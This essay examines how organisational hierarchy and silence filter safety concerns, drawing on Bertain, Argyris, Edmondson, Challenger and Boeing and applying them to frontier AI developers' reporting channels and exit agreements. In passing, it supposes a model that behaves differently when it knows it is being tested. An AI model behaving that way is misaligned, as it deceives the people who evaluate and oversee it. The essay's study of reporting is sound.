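# The tribal knowledge paradox in AI developers and its effect on internal safety reporting

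## What the tribal knowledge paradox says and how to test it on AI developers

The tribal knowledge paradox is a management consulting term for a pattern in which managers say that the business depends on what its people know, but run it through reporting lines, departments and habits that discourage people from passing that knowledge on. Leonard Bertain, a consultant in Oakland, California, had factories in mind when he described it. The paradox may also apply to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, where the knowledge that goes unshared can concern a danger to people outside the company, and where managers have publicly promised to listen. Testing whether it does requires a clearer statement of the paradox than Bertain needed.

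### Tribal and tacit knowledge

Tribal knowledge is what people in an organisation know from experience and have not written down, including how things really work. In a bakery, for example, everyone on the early shift might know that the left-hand oven runs hot and that the owner won't tolerate criticism of the new mixer. Neither fact is in the recipe book, but a new baker could learn both in a minute if somebody chose to mention them.

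Tacit knowledge is harder to hand over because the person who has it cannot fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea in 1958, later summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. A baker's skill at kneading is one example. In 1985 the Japanese manufacturer Matsushita was developing a home bread machine and could not get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After imitating him and practicing for a while, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then spent a year building the movement into a prototype.

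The two kinds overlap, but they can go unshared for different reasons. If nobody mentions the hot oven, it is fair to ask what made people reluctant. The baker, however, could not have explained his twist even in a friendly kitchen. An engineer at an AI company may likewise sense that a model is behaving oddly and be unable to say why, and in that case hierarchy may have nothing to do with why management doesn't know.

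### Bertain's fable and its two halves

Bertain earned a doctorate in nuclear physics before he became a consultant, and since 1985 he has run the War on Waste, a training programme for companies. *The Tribal Knowledge Paradox* (2010), which he reworked from an earlier book, presents the programme through a story about a laid-off worker. He reissued it in 2014 as *The War on Waste Paradox*, renaming the paradox but keeping the same worker and programme.

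The hero is a machinist who loses his job when his firm closes. Its last boss, whom the workers called Darth Vader, took no advice from anyone. The machinist finds work at Quality Pumps, whose owner, Mr. Grimes, hires a consultant named Dr. Elbie (the author's initials, said aloud). Grimes would like to train only his managers and let them brief everybody else. Elbie refuses, saying that little of the training would reach the workers that way. As Bertain explains in the notes to *A Consortium of Problem Solvers Podcast of Len Bertain's Audio Books*, a series in which he reads his books aloud, every team in the programme looks for a waste that costs the company $100,000 a year and that it can fix for less than $2,000, then presents its proposal to the chief executive. The programme promises, under a rule called No Blame, that nobody will suffer for what the teams uncover.

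Over these lessons, Elbie helps Grimes see the paradox, which is a conflict between rhetoric and structure. Managers like to say that success depends on the workforce's knowledge and skills, but the organisation chart, the procedures and managers' own actions discourage the flow of information. Bertain's usual example is the manager who says "I trust my people" but means only some of them. He blames management. He writes that engaging the rank and file "is contrary to most corporate organizations and structures", and that most managers lack the skill to do it.

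Bertain describes several ways the structure does damage. Managers have trouble accepting ideas other than their own, so ideas that workers send up the chain of command go nowhere. For years his remedy was a review board that took ideas directly from staff and answered only to the chief executive. Departments also isolate themselves from one another. At one of the big American carmakers, he wanted an empty box on the shop floor to trigger an order to a supplier. The request had to go from the line manager's boss up to the head of manufacturing, across to the chief financial officer and down to an accountant.

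Workers also keep quiet because they fear the boss. In one of Bertain's classes, a team sat silent until he asked a member whether anything in the job made him angry. The man said he hated changing a machine's setup for a rush order that was still sitting there days later. The chief executive walked in and said the company had solved the rush-order problem a couple of months earlier. Bertain handed him a pad and sent him out with the team to list every rush order more than two weeks old, and they filled a page in fifteen minutes. The chief executive turned out to have caused the problem himself by writing a memo that all rush jobs must meet their delivery dates. The scheduler and the foreman had quietly changed the procedure so that he would not shout at them. Getting them to admit it took what Bertain calls "a good deal of coercion".

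This is a single anecdote, and it reflects best on the man telling it, but it is his clearest illustration of the paradox. The person in charge sincerely believed something false about his own factory. People a short walk away knew it was false, and staying silent was a sensible response to how he ran the factory.

Bertain's definition of tribal knowledge covers everything the organisation knows, including what is "wrong, imprecise, and useless" and what employees hide on purpose. He mentions an assembler who can join two casings that nobody else can fit together, and who keeps the trick to himself because it makes him hard to sack. In the fable, a member of staff guards special information that turns out to be wrong and to have wasted the factory's time. So workers can be the ones who withhold knowledge, and what they eventually share may be mistaken. Anyone who applies the idea to AI safety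 has to allow for both possibilities, and not assume that the worried employee is always right.

### A consultant's observation

The paradox is a consultant's observation and not a tested theory. Bertain and a fellow consultant, George Sibbald, say in their audiobook *Tribal Knowledge Paradigm* that they found no acceptable definitions of tribal knowledge and so "made up our own". Their definition is wider than the usual one, which covers only knowledge that an organisation needs and has failed to write down.

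The evidence for the idea is Bertain's own experience, which is hard to check. He says he has worked with more than 150 companies and 50,000 employees. His best figure is a return of 3,805 per cent for 23 companies over two years, about 38 dollars for each dollar spent, which he says the State of California audited. If accurate, that figure measures what a training course was worth to the firms that bought it. It does not show how common the mismatch between rhetoric and structure is, or whether hierarchy was why the savings had gone unnoticed, and he offers no comparison with similar firms that did not take the course.

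Some of Bertain's later claims are nearly true by definition. He reports that every client of his online service has become a "Quantum Leap Company", his name for a firm in which new ideas keep coming, but in the same notes he says a client becomes one once its chief executive has paid for the service for more than a year.

The observation may still be true, and many people who have worked in a large organisation will recognise it. But he sells a solution to the problem he describes, which is a reason to treat his account of it with care. The paradox is best treated as a hypothesis about AI developers, which might hold at some and not at others.

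### Where safety information has to go

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies for handling severe risks from their models. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023, and the latest revision it lists is from February 2026. Under this policy, a model that reaches a set level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone produce chemical or biological weapons, must have stronger safeguards. In December 2025, Anthropic added a second framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and with other regulation.

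Frameworks like these depend on people telling each other when a model has crossed a threshold, a test was too easy, or a safeguard everyone relies on has stopped working. The person who notices often won't be the executive who decides whether to release the model.

Safety information can move in three directions. It can go up, to managers, executives and the board. Anthropic, for example, writes a risk report every three to six months and shares it with its directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of them. Such a report can only be as good as what its writers have heard from the people doing the work. Information can also go sideways, between teams, which was the problem in the example of the carmaker's empty box. At an AI developer, the people who test a model for signs of sabotage need to know what the people who train it changed last week.

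The remaining direction is outward, to the public or the state, through published reports, outside evaluators, regulators or the press. Bertain had little to say about it. If a pump factory wasted money, that mostly concerned its owner, but a flaw in a frontier model may harm people who have never dealt with the company, which gives them some claim to know about it. A developer also has its best reasons for withholding information from outsiders, since a rival or a hostile government could use much of what its staff know.

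Separating what a company tells outsiders from what its staff tell one another prevents confusion. A company might publish long reports while its teams barely speak to one another, or say almost nothing in public while its staff argue about everything internally. A non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids current or former employees to criticise the company, restricts what they say to outsiders. It is weak evidence about whether an engineer can raise a concern with the head of research, although people who fear the company's lawyers may well say less internally too.

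### What the developers say in public

The paradox only arises if a company claims to value what its staff think. A company that had never claimed this might be badly run, but that would not be a paradox. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made statements of this general kind.

When OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January, it wrote that "rigorous debate about AI is essential to ensuring that AI is safe". It gave this belief as its reason for having a policy that lets employees raise issues and forbids retaliation, which is harm to someone's job, pay or standing because they raised a concern. It added that current and former employees may still not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cited the technology's importance to national security. Praising debate while restricting disclosure does not by itself demonstrate the paradox, because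 the restriction covers only what leaves the company, and an employee could obey it fully while telling the board everything.

Anthropic says in the 23 July 2026 version of its hub that its channels let staff escalate "everything from immediate concerns to long-term safety risks". It also says confidentiality protections are in place "so that employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation".

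Both companies promise to listen to staff, but neither quite says, as Bertain's managers do, that safety depends on what staff know. OpenAI comes closer, since a debate needs people with something to contribute. Anthropic's hub lists nine techniques for assessing risk, and the experts mentioned in that list are from outside the company. Employees appear in it as testers and researchers, and their concerns come up later, under whistleblowing. The companies' language is therefore cooler and more legal in tone than the managers'. The statements are also written for outsiders. Anthropic's hub exists to show how the company is meeting voluntary commitments such as the G7 code of conduct for AI developers, so it will present the company favorably. The statements are weak evidence of how either company works from day to day, but they record what each has promised, which can then be compared with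 its conduct.

### Three claims that evidence could settle

Stated loosely, the paradox fits almost any company when things are going badly. It becomes testable when split into three claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

The claim about knowledge is that staff know safety-relevant things that leaders do not. A dated message or test result would support it if it showed that an engineer had seen a problem and the responsible executive had not. Evidence that leaders saw the same results would count against it. The engineer's concern must also have been correct, or at least reasonable given what people knew then. Tribal knowledge includes mistakes, so a long list of worried employees shows disagreement inside a company but does not by itself show that leaders were missing anything.

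The structural claim is that something in the organisation keeps this knowledge from spreading. Testing it requires evidence of a specific cause, such as a contract, a barrier between projects, a manager who withholds bad news, or what happened to the last person who spoke up. It also requires ruling out other explanations. The knowledge may be tacit, the employee may be guarding it as the assembler guarded his casings, or everyone may have been too busy to share it. Counting reports is of limited help. If a safety hotline receives no calls in a year, the staff may be frightened, they may have had nothing to report, or they may have resolved problems informally.

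The paradox matters because of its claim about consequences, that the blockage makes safety reporting and decisions worse. Evidence for this claim would be a decision that would have gone differently if the information had arrived. This is the hardest of the three claims to establish. Cases where leaders hear a warning, understand it and go ahead anyway can look like evidence for it. Those decisions may be reckless, but the information got through, and a better channel would not have changed them.

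Bertain could settle his rush-order question by walking round the shop with a pad of paper, but outsiders cannot do that at an AI company. Most of the testimony comes from employees under confidentiality agreements, former employees who left unhappy, or companies with a reputation to protect, all of whom have something at stake. If the paradox held strongly, less of the evidence for it would surface, but a scarcity of evidence does not prove that it holds.

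Four groups have taken positions on these claims. Researchers who study organisations argue that any hierarchy filters what its staff know, so they expect AI developers to show the pattern unless they work against it. Former employees and campaigners say developers deter disclosure through contracts, money and the treatment of people who speak up. Defenders of secrecy reply that restricting information is itself a safety measure, because what staff know could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The developers say that concerns travel well enough through everyday discussion, and that formal channels exist for those that discussion fails to resolve.

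## The view from organisational research that hierarchy filters what staff know

Organisational researchers think that bad news tends not to reach the top of any hierarchy, even when the people there want to hear it. They have better evidence for this than Bertain had for his paradox, and a fuller explanation. If they are right, even an AI developer whose leaders want to hear bad news would need to take deliberate steps to get it from staff.

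### What people profess and what they do

Bertain's manager who says "I trust my people" but means only some of them is probably not lying. In the early 1970s Chris Argyris of Harvard and Donald Schön of MIT developed terms that describe people like him. An espoused theory is what people say, and usually believe, about the rules that govern their actions. A theory-in-use is the set of rules they actually follow, which an observer has to infer from their behaviour. The idea came from a project to train school administrators as reformers. In the preface to their 1974 book, which M. D. Gall quotes, Argyris and Schön suggest that the trainees struggled less because the new theories were difficult than because old ones already governed their practice.

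People rarely notice the gap in themselves. In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, Argyris gives an example from his 15 years of studying management consultants. A manager at a leading consultancy thought his team could have done better on a recent project, so he called a meeting to review it. He brought in an outsider the team trusted, had the meeting recorded, and told everyone that no subject was off limits, including his own behaviour. The team criticised him for about three hours, and he accepted much of what they said. When he then asked what mistakes they might have made themselves, they blamed the clients and the managers. When asked why they had said none of this during the project, one of them replied, "We didn't want to be seen as whining."

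This manager did nearly everything a consultant could have asked of him, but his staff still kept their complaints to themselves until it was too late to help the client. That is evidence against blaming management, as Bertain would. Argyris thought that highly educated professionals were especially likely to behave this way, because they had seldom failed and didn't know how to cope with failure. Frontier AI developers recruit much the same kind of people.

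Some errors are also easier to report than others. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) compares most learning in organisations to a thermostat that switches the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees. He calls this single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, the organisation would also question whether 68 was the right setting. He argues that organisations are good at correcting errors that embarrass nobody, but bad at correcting those that call their objectives or somebody's competence into question. This suggests that staff at an AI developer would find it easier to report that a test for dangerous capabilities had crashed than that the company had set the danger threshold in the wrong place.

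Adding a reporting system may not help with the more difficult errors. Argyris advised a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would ease the rivalry. A year after they got both, some errors had gone, but the more difficult ones were now hidden inside the new system.

His theory is difficult to refute. He says that people accused of reasoning defensively inevitably respond with more defensive reasoning, so a denial counts as confirmation. He also says that his model of blocked learning fits every organisation he and Schön had studied, so it is little help in judging whether one AI company is worse than another. The distinction between espoused theory and theory-in-use is still useful. What OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly about welcoming concerns is an espoused theory. It may be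 entirely sincere, but only their conduct can show their theory-in-use.

### Why staff keep quiet together

Argyris mostly described individuals and small teams. In *Organizational silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken, two management professors at New York University, asked why employees throughout an organisation withhold information about potential problems. They called this organisational silence.

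Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence to managers' fears and assumptions. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of their paper, they write that managers find criticism from below more threatening and less believable than criticism from above. Many also assume, usually without saying so, that employees are self-interested and that disagreement is a sign of an unhealthy organisation. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, seldom ask for opinions and get irritated with people who bring bad news.

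Employees then compare notes and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, though they may exaggerate. If a woman objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, word will spread that she was punished for objecting, even if the two events are unrelated. Managers hear no complaints and assume that employees agree. Morrison and Milliken expect silence to be worse in tall hierarchies and under top teams that have been together for a long time. They also expect shared beliefs about speaking up to form faster among employees whose jobs depend on one another, because those employees talk more. AI developers probably meet this last condition, since the people who train a model are in frequent contact with the people who test it.

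This theory explains how silence develops, but evidence is also needed on how common silence is. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 part-time MBA students at a large urban university who worked full time in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said outright that they were not.

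Employees most often avoided raising the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%). Problems with how the organisation worked came next (35%), and 20% mentioned ethics or fairness. Asked why they stayed silent, 30% said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, and 25% thought that speaking would make no difference. Only 22.5% mentioned retaliation or punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. These categories overlap because people could give several reasons, but their order matters for anyone designing a policy, since a rule against retaliation does little for an employee who mainly worries about what colleagues will think of her.

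In 26 of the 34 cases, the person said colleagues also knew about the issue and felt unable to raise it. The silence over Bertain's rush orders was also shared.

The participants were few, young and all business students. Anyone who had stayed silent even once in several years of work was included in the 85%, and the interviewers did not count the concerns that the same people had raised successfully. Milliken and colleagues suspect that the figure is, if anything, too low, because MBA students like to think they speak their minds. The study is good evidence that silence is common, but only weak evidence of how much important information a company loses as a result.

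### How warnings disappear between levels

An employee who does speak up usually tells a manager, who has to tell another manager, and so on. Most warnings can be lost along the way without anyone behaving scandalously. For example, if managers at each of four levels pass on 80% of the warnings they receive, only 41% (0.8 to the fourth power) reach the chief executive.

A second route lets more warnings through. If the company also has a hotline to the board that carries 30% of warnings and works independently of the chain, a warning is lost only when both routes fail. That happens 41% of the time (0.59 × 0.70), so 59% of warnings get through. The table repeats the calculation for different levels of candour among managers.

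| Share of warnings each level passes on | Share reaching the top through four levels | Share reaching the top with an independent 30% route added |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 87% |
| 90% | 66% | 76% |
| 80% | 41% | 59% |
| 60% | 13% | 39% |

The second route helps most where the chain works worst, which is a good argument for having one. But the figures in the last column hold only if the two routes fail for unrelated reasons, and in practice the reasons are often the same. An engineer who is too frightened to tell her manager may also be too frightened to call the hotline. The people who answer it may work for the executive she is complaining about, or they may ask her manager whether the matter is serious. If the hotline carries only warnings that the chain would have carried anyway, the total stays at 41%.

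The economist Oliver Williamson built a model of this kind in 1967 to explain why firms do not grow forever. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers, so the four handovers in the warning example would need five levels. If the fraction at each handover is *a*, the control left at the bottom is *a* to the power *n* − 1. If 90% of instructions survive one handover and 95% of those survive the next, 85.5% reach the worker intact.

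Williamson was mainly interested in whether workers do what the boss wants, but he thought that information also gets distorted on its way up, even when everybody has the same goals. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and drawings along a chain. In one of them, 18 people each redrew the previous person's sketch of an owl. The last drawing was recognisably a cat, even though nobody had changed it out of fear of a boss.

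In real organisations, some things pass through the hierarchy with less loss than others. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, an analysis of 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments, distinguishes control of what people produce from control of how they behave. Control of output passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control of behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The questionnaires covered control, not warnings, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a benchmark score might reach the head of an AI company unchanged while a researcher's doubts about how the team got that score stay several levels below.

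Models like these also depend heavily on their assumptions. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn wanted to show that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In an earlier version of their model, control never collapsed. After they assumed that communication deteriorates faster as the boss's picture of reality gets worse, it collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten simulated runs. That may be a fair assumption, and they say the model proves nothing. The 80% in the warning example deserves the same caution, since nobody has measured the equivalent figure at an AI developer.

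*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* applies Williamson's approach to remedies, comparing dual hierarchies, mentoring and stronger ties between managers and their subordinates in simulated organisations of three to 11 levels. A dual hierarchy is a more elaborate version of the second route, and it has the same weakness if both hierarchies answer to the same person.

### Whether speaking up seems worth it

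Someone must first decide to send the warning. Suppose an engineer has a safety concern, and fixing the problem would be worth 100 units to her. (These numbers are illustrative too.) She thinks there is a 20% chance that raising it will change anything, so the expected benefit is 20. The effort of writing it up is equivalent to a loss of 5. She also sees a 5% chance of losing 400, perhaps through a stalled career or the loss of unvested equity, meaning shares she will receive only if she stays. That adds an expected loss of 20, for a total of 25. Because this exceeds the expected benefit, she keeps quiet.

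If she thought the chance of changing something was 40%, the expected benefit would be 40 and she would speak, even though the danger to her is the same. Futility can silence people even when they have no reason to fear retaliation. With no risk of it, she would still say nothing if she thought her chance of success was only 4%, because the expected benefit of 4 is less than the effort of 5. Rumour can also silence people. If gossip persuades her that the risk of retaliation is 10% rather than 5%, the expected cost rises to 45, and she stays quiet even with a 40% chance of success.

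There is some direct evidence that futility matters. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, Morrison and two colleagues found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. A company might therefore hear more from staff by visibly acting on a few reports than by rewriting its non-retaliation policy.

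The 100 in the sum is only what fixing the problem is worth to the engineer, and this matters more for AI than for most industries. If the danger is mainly to strangers, as it may be with a frontier model, fixing the problem could be worth far more to them than to her. She might then make a decision that is reasonable for her but terrible for everybody else.

People do not usually make calculations of this kind. Milliken and colleagues also compare silence to weighing expected harms, but add that fear makes people recall frightening examples and so overestimate the danger. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, a later study of teams and their managers, points out that the usual remedies for silence assume employees reason deliberately about risk and effectiveness. If silence is partly a habit that employees brought from earlier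 jobs, a new policy might change the actual risks and benefits of speaking up without changing what anybody does.

### Hospital units that reported more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight hospital units and found higher detected rates of drug errors where staff gave better ratings to their nurse manager and their unit. Amy Edmondson had expected well-run units to make fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to be making more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

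Edmondson brought in a second researcher to observe the units and interview staff, without telling him what she had found or suspected. He described large differences in how people treated mistakes. In the units that reported most, nurses said errors were natural and documenting them was normal. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse in one of the stricter units who had made a mistake: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate reflects both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She thought that where errors have serious consequences, willingness might matter more.

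The study covered only eight units, and the friendlier ones may also have made somewhat more mistakes. Her finding is still a serious problem for judging AI developers by their number of internal safety reports, because the company with more reports could be the safer one. A regulator that treated a high count as a bad sign would then be rewarding the company whose staff were more afraid to report.

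She also told Harvard Magazine that this arose within small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depended on particular doctors and nurse managers rather than on organisational culture. If AI companies are similar, it may make little sense to ask whether OpenAI or Anthropic is open to bad news, because one team at either company might discuss every failed test while another hides its own.

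### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stop the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, from working, and recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. During a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still objected. The shuttle exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

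The officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know about the original recommendation against launching, the engineers' continuing opposition, or the recent history of O-ring trouble. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The paradox's claim about consequences requires this kind of evidence.

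But managers at Thiokol and Marshall heard the engineers' warning clearly and overruled it, and as a result it never reached the next level of management. William Rogers, the commission's chairman, told four senior shuttle officials that recommendations "were not fully understood by you or conveyed to you", the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

NASA's safety staff were a second route on paper, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed that no witness had mentioned them in many hours of testimony. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown didn't include one.

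The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible with great care. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all and two were lost, about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

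Feynman's figures for the main engines do not split as clearly between managers and engineers. NASA's managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Marshall, who reported to them, said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer said 1 or 2 in 100. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, closer to the managers' figure than to Marshall's, so working on the hardware did not guarantee a realistic estimate. Feynman also left open whether managers were exaggerating for "internal or external consumption". If they gave their figure to impress Congress but privately believed another, the gap between the estimates would be evidence of salesmanship rather than blocked information.

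Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, that gives a different explanation. She used "structural secrecy" to describe how an organisation's division of labour, rules and paperwork keep people from understanding what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists see their own piece of a problem. Each review condenses the one before it, and a manager who receives hundreds of pages may still not learn which paragraph matters.

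Vaughan also argued that, over successive flights, the engineers themselves had come to accept O-ring damage as a tolerable risk. Feynman similarly noticed that officials treated erosion of the seals as safe because earlier shuttles had survived it, even though the designers had never expected any erosion. Managers' failure to listen to engineers is therefore only part of the explanation for Challenger. Some of the tribal knowledge was itself wrong, which Bertain's definition of the term allows for.

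### Boeing

Boeing is a more recent example, and it already had the reporting systems that reformers usually ask for. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress required the US Federal Aviation Administration to convene an expert panel to review the company's safety culture. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

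The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing had published safety commitments and had a channel for reporting concerns called Speak Up, but employees found the company's procedures confusing, and some of those interviewed doubted that its reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The doubters included people who do certification work on the regulator's behalf. Boeing had changed who managed those employees to make interference harder. The panel thought this was an improvement, but said the new arrangement still left room for retaliation through salaries and the rankings that decide who gets furloughed.

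This is an unusually clear case of an espoused theory differing from a theory-in-use. It supports the claim that something in the structure discourages reporting. It is weaker evidence about consequences, because the panel studied a culture rather than particular accidents. Its interviews record what employees believed would happen to them, and those beliefs are enough to explain their silence whether or not they were correct.

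### The filtering that leaders need

An organisation in which every concern reached the chief executive would not work either, so somebody has to decide which ones she reads. If a company had 2,000 employees who each raised one concern a month, and the chief executive spent ten minutes on each, she would need 333 hours a month, about twice an ordinary working month.

Argyris criticises managers, but he accepts that senior managers have limited attention, so the information they use has to be abstract and leave out most of what is particular to each situation. He suggests that managing by "optimal gaps" in one's knowledge may be part of managing well. The people closest to the work tend to have detailed, private knowledge that is hard to compare with anyone else's. A chief executive who relied on it directly might be swayed by whichever researcher told the most vivid story.

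The argument is a good one, and it means that a lost warning is not automatically a failure. A manager who discovers that an alarming test result came from a typing error is right to stop it there. A hierarchy's value as a filter depends on which warnings it stops. If each of four levels passed on 99% of serious warnings and 20% of trivial ones, the hierarchy would work very well, because 96% of the serious warnings would reach the top along with fewer than 1 in 500 of the trivial ones. The research on silence suggests that real hierarchies select partly for comfort, so that a warning is less likely to be passed up the more it embarrasses somebody senior. For example, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that as the problems with the booster joints grew in number and severity, NASA minimised them in management briefings and reports, whereas a filter that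 sorted by importance would have given them more prominence.

### How far the research carries over to AI developers

None of these researchers studied an AI company, and the organisations they did study differ from one in ways that cut in both directions.

Hospitals, NASA and Boeing mostly dealt with known kinds of failure. A nurse can tell that a patient received the wrong dose, and an engineer can measure how far hot gas has eroded a seal. Someone at an AI developer who thinks that a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested may have no such definite evidence. That makes the warning easier to dismiss, which worsens the filtering problem, but it also makes the warning more likely to be mistaken, so some filtering is more reasonable. Feynman could compare the managers' estimate with a record of nearly 2,900 rocket flights. There is no comparable record of catastrophes caused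 by frontier models, so researchers and executives at an AI company could disagree just as widely about risk without anyone being able to tell who was right.

Aviation also has an established regulator and decades of experience with reporting systems, while AI developers have newer rules and channels. These newer systems don't necessarily work worse, since Boeing's employees distrusted theirs despite aviation's advantages. But when a warning stalls inside an AI company, employees have had fewer well-tested ways to raise it outside.

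The Challenger and Boeing cases are well known because they ended in disaster. Successes don't get the same kind of investigation, so it is hard to know how many organisations filter bad news just as heavily without such consequences. Edmondson's study is more useful here because she chose her units without knowing which had the worse record, and teams in the same building still differed enormously. The research gives good reason to expect some filtering at AI developers, but much less reason to expect the same amount at each.

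AI developers may also have shorter chains of command than NASA or Boeing, at least while they are young. With two handovers instead of four, the share of warnings reaching the top in the earlier example rises from 41% to 64%. If a researcher can message the chief executive directly, no manager in between can drop the warning. Whether it gets through then depends on whether the researcher thinks it is worth sending and whether the chief executive reads it.

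## The view of former employees and campaigners that developers penalise disclosure

Some former employees of AI developers, and the campaigners who support them, explain lost warnings more bluntly than researchers who study hierarchies do. They say the companies penalise people for speaking. This is easier to check than most claims about a company's culture, because contracts are deliberately drafted and signed and copies survive, whereas a manager may soften bad news without noticing. However, nearly all the contracts that have come to light restrict only what people may tell outsiders.

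### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024. In May, he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He said this had cost him his vested equity (shares he had already earned), which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

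Kelsey Piper of Vox reported OpenAI's exit terms on 17 May and published the documents five days later. Departing employees with vested equity had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose the equity. Those who signed the exit papers also promised never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that this was true for everyone.

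In return for the promise, departing employees kept shares they thought they already owned. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

One former employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then changed the threat, telling him he would be ineligible for future tender offers. These are occasional sales that a private company organises so that staff can cash in shares they cannot sell on a stock exchange. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had not taken anybody's equity and still make his shares worth much less to him, because he might never be able to sell them.

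OpenAI says it never cancelled any vested equity, but such a threat can work even if nobody carries it out. Suppose a departing employee held $1.7 million in shares and thought there was only a one in ten chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she refused to sign. Refusing would cost her $170,000 on average, and she would gain only the freedom to make criticisms she might never want to make. Kokotajlo wrote that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Most of the former employees in Vox's account signed.

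Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any document, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. AIWI traces the practice back to 2017.

If Altman's account is accurate, he was much like the chief executive in Bertain's rush-order story, who did not know what was going on in his own factory. The secrecy clause would have made that more likely, because the people who knew the terms best had promised not to discuss them. But in April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity. Vox found that these let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and choose who could take part in tender offers,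 at its "sole and absolute discretion". His signature shows that he was responsible for the terms, but it does not prove that he knew them, because executives do sign papers they have not read closely. Kwon's message is more awkward for the company because, by his own account, some of its leaders knew of the problem for about a month, yet former staff heard that they were free only after the press had reported it.

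On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC (2024) that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes those released as a majority of past employees.

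### Anthropic's severance agreements

Two months later, Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote on LessWrong that the company had also included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had come to see that this conflicted with its mission, and that it had never tied the terms to vested equity.

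McCandlish said Anthropic had been removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June. According to AIWI's summary of the promise, anyone who had signed one could now say so, and the company would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. When readers pressed him about secrecy, McCandlish replied that he was not claiming Anthropic had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement".

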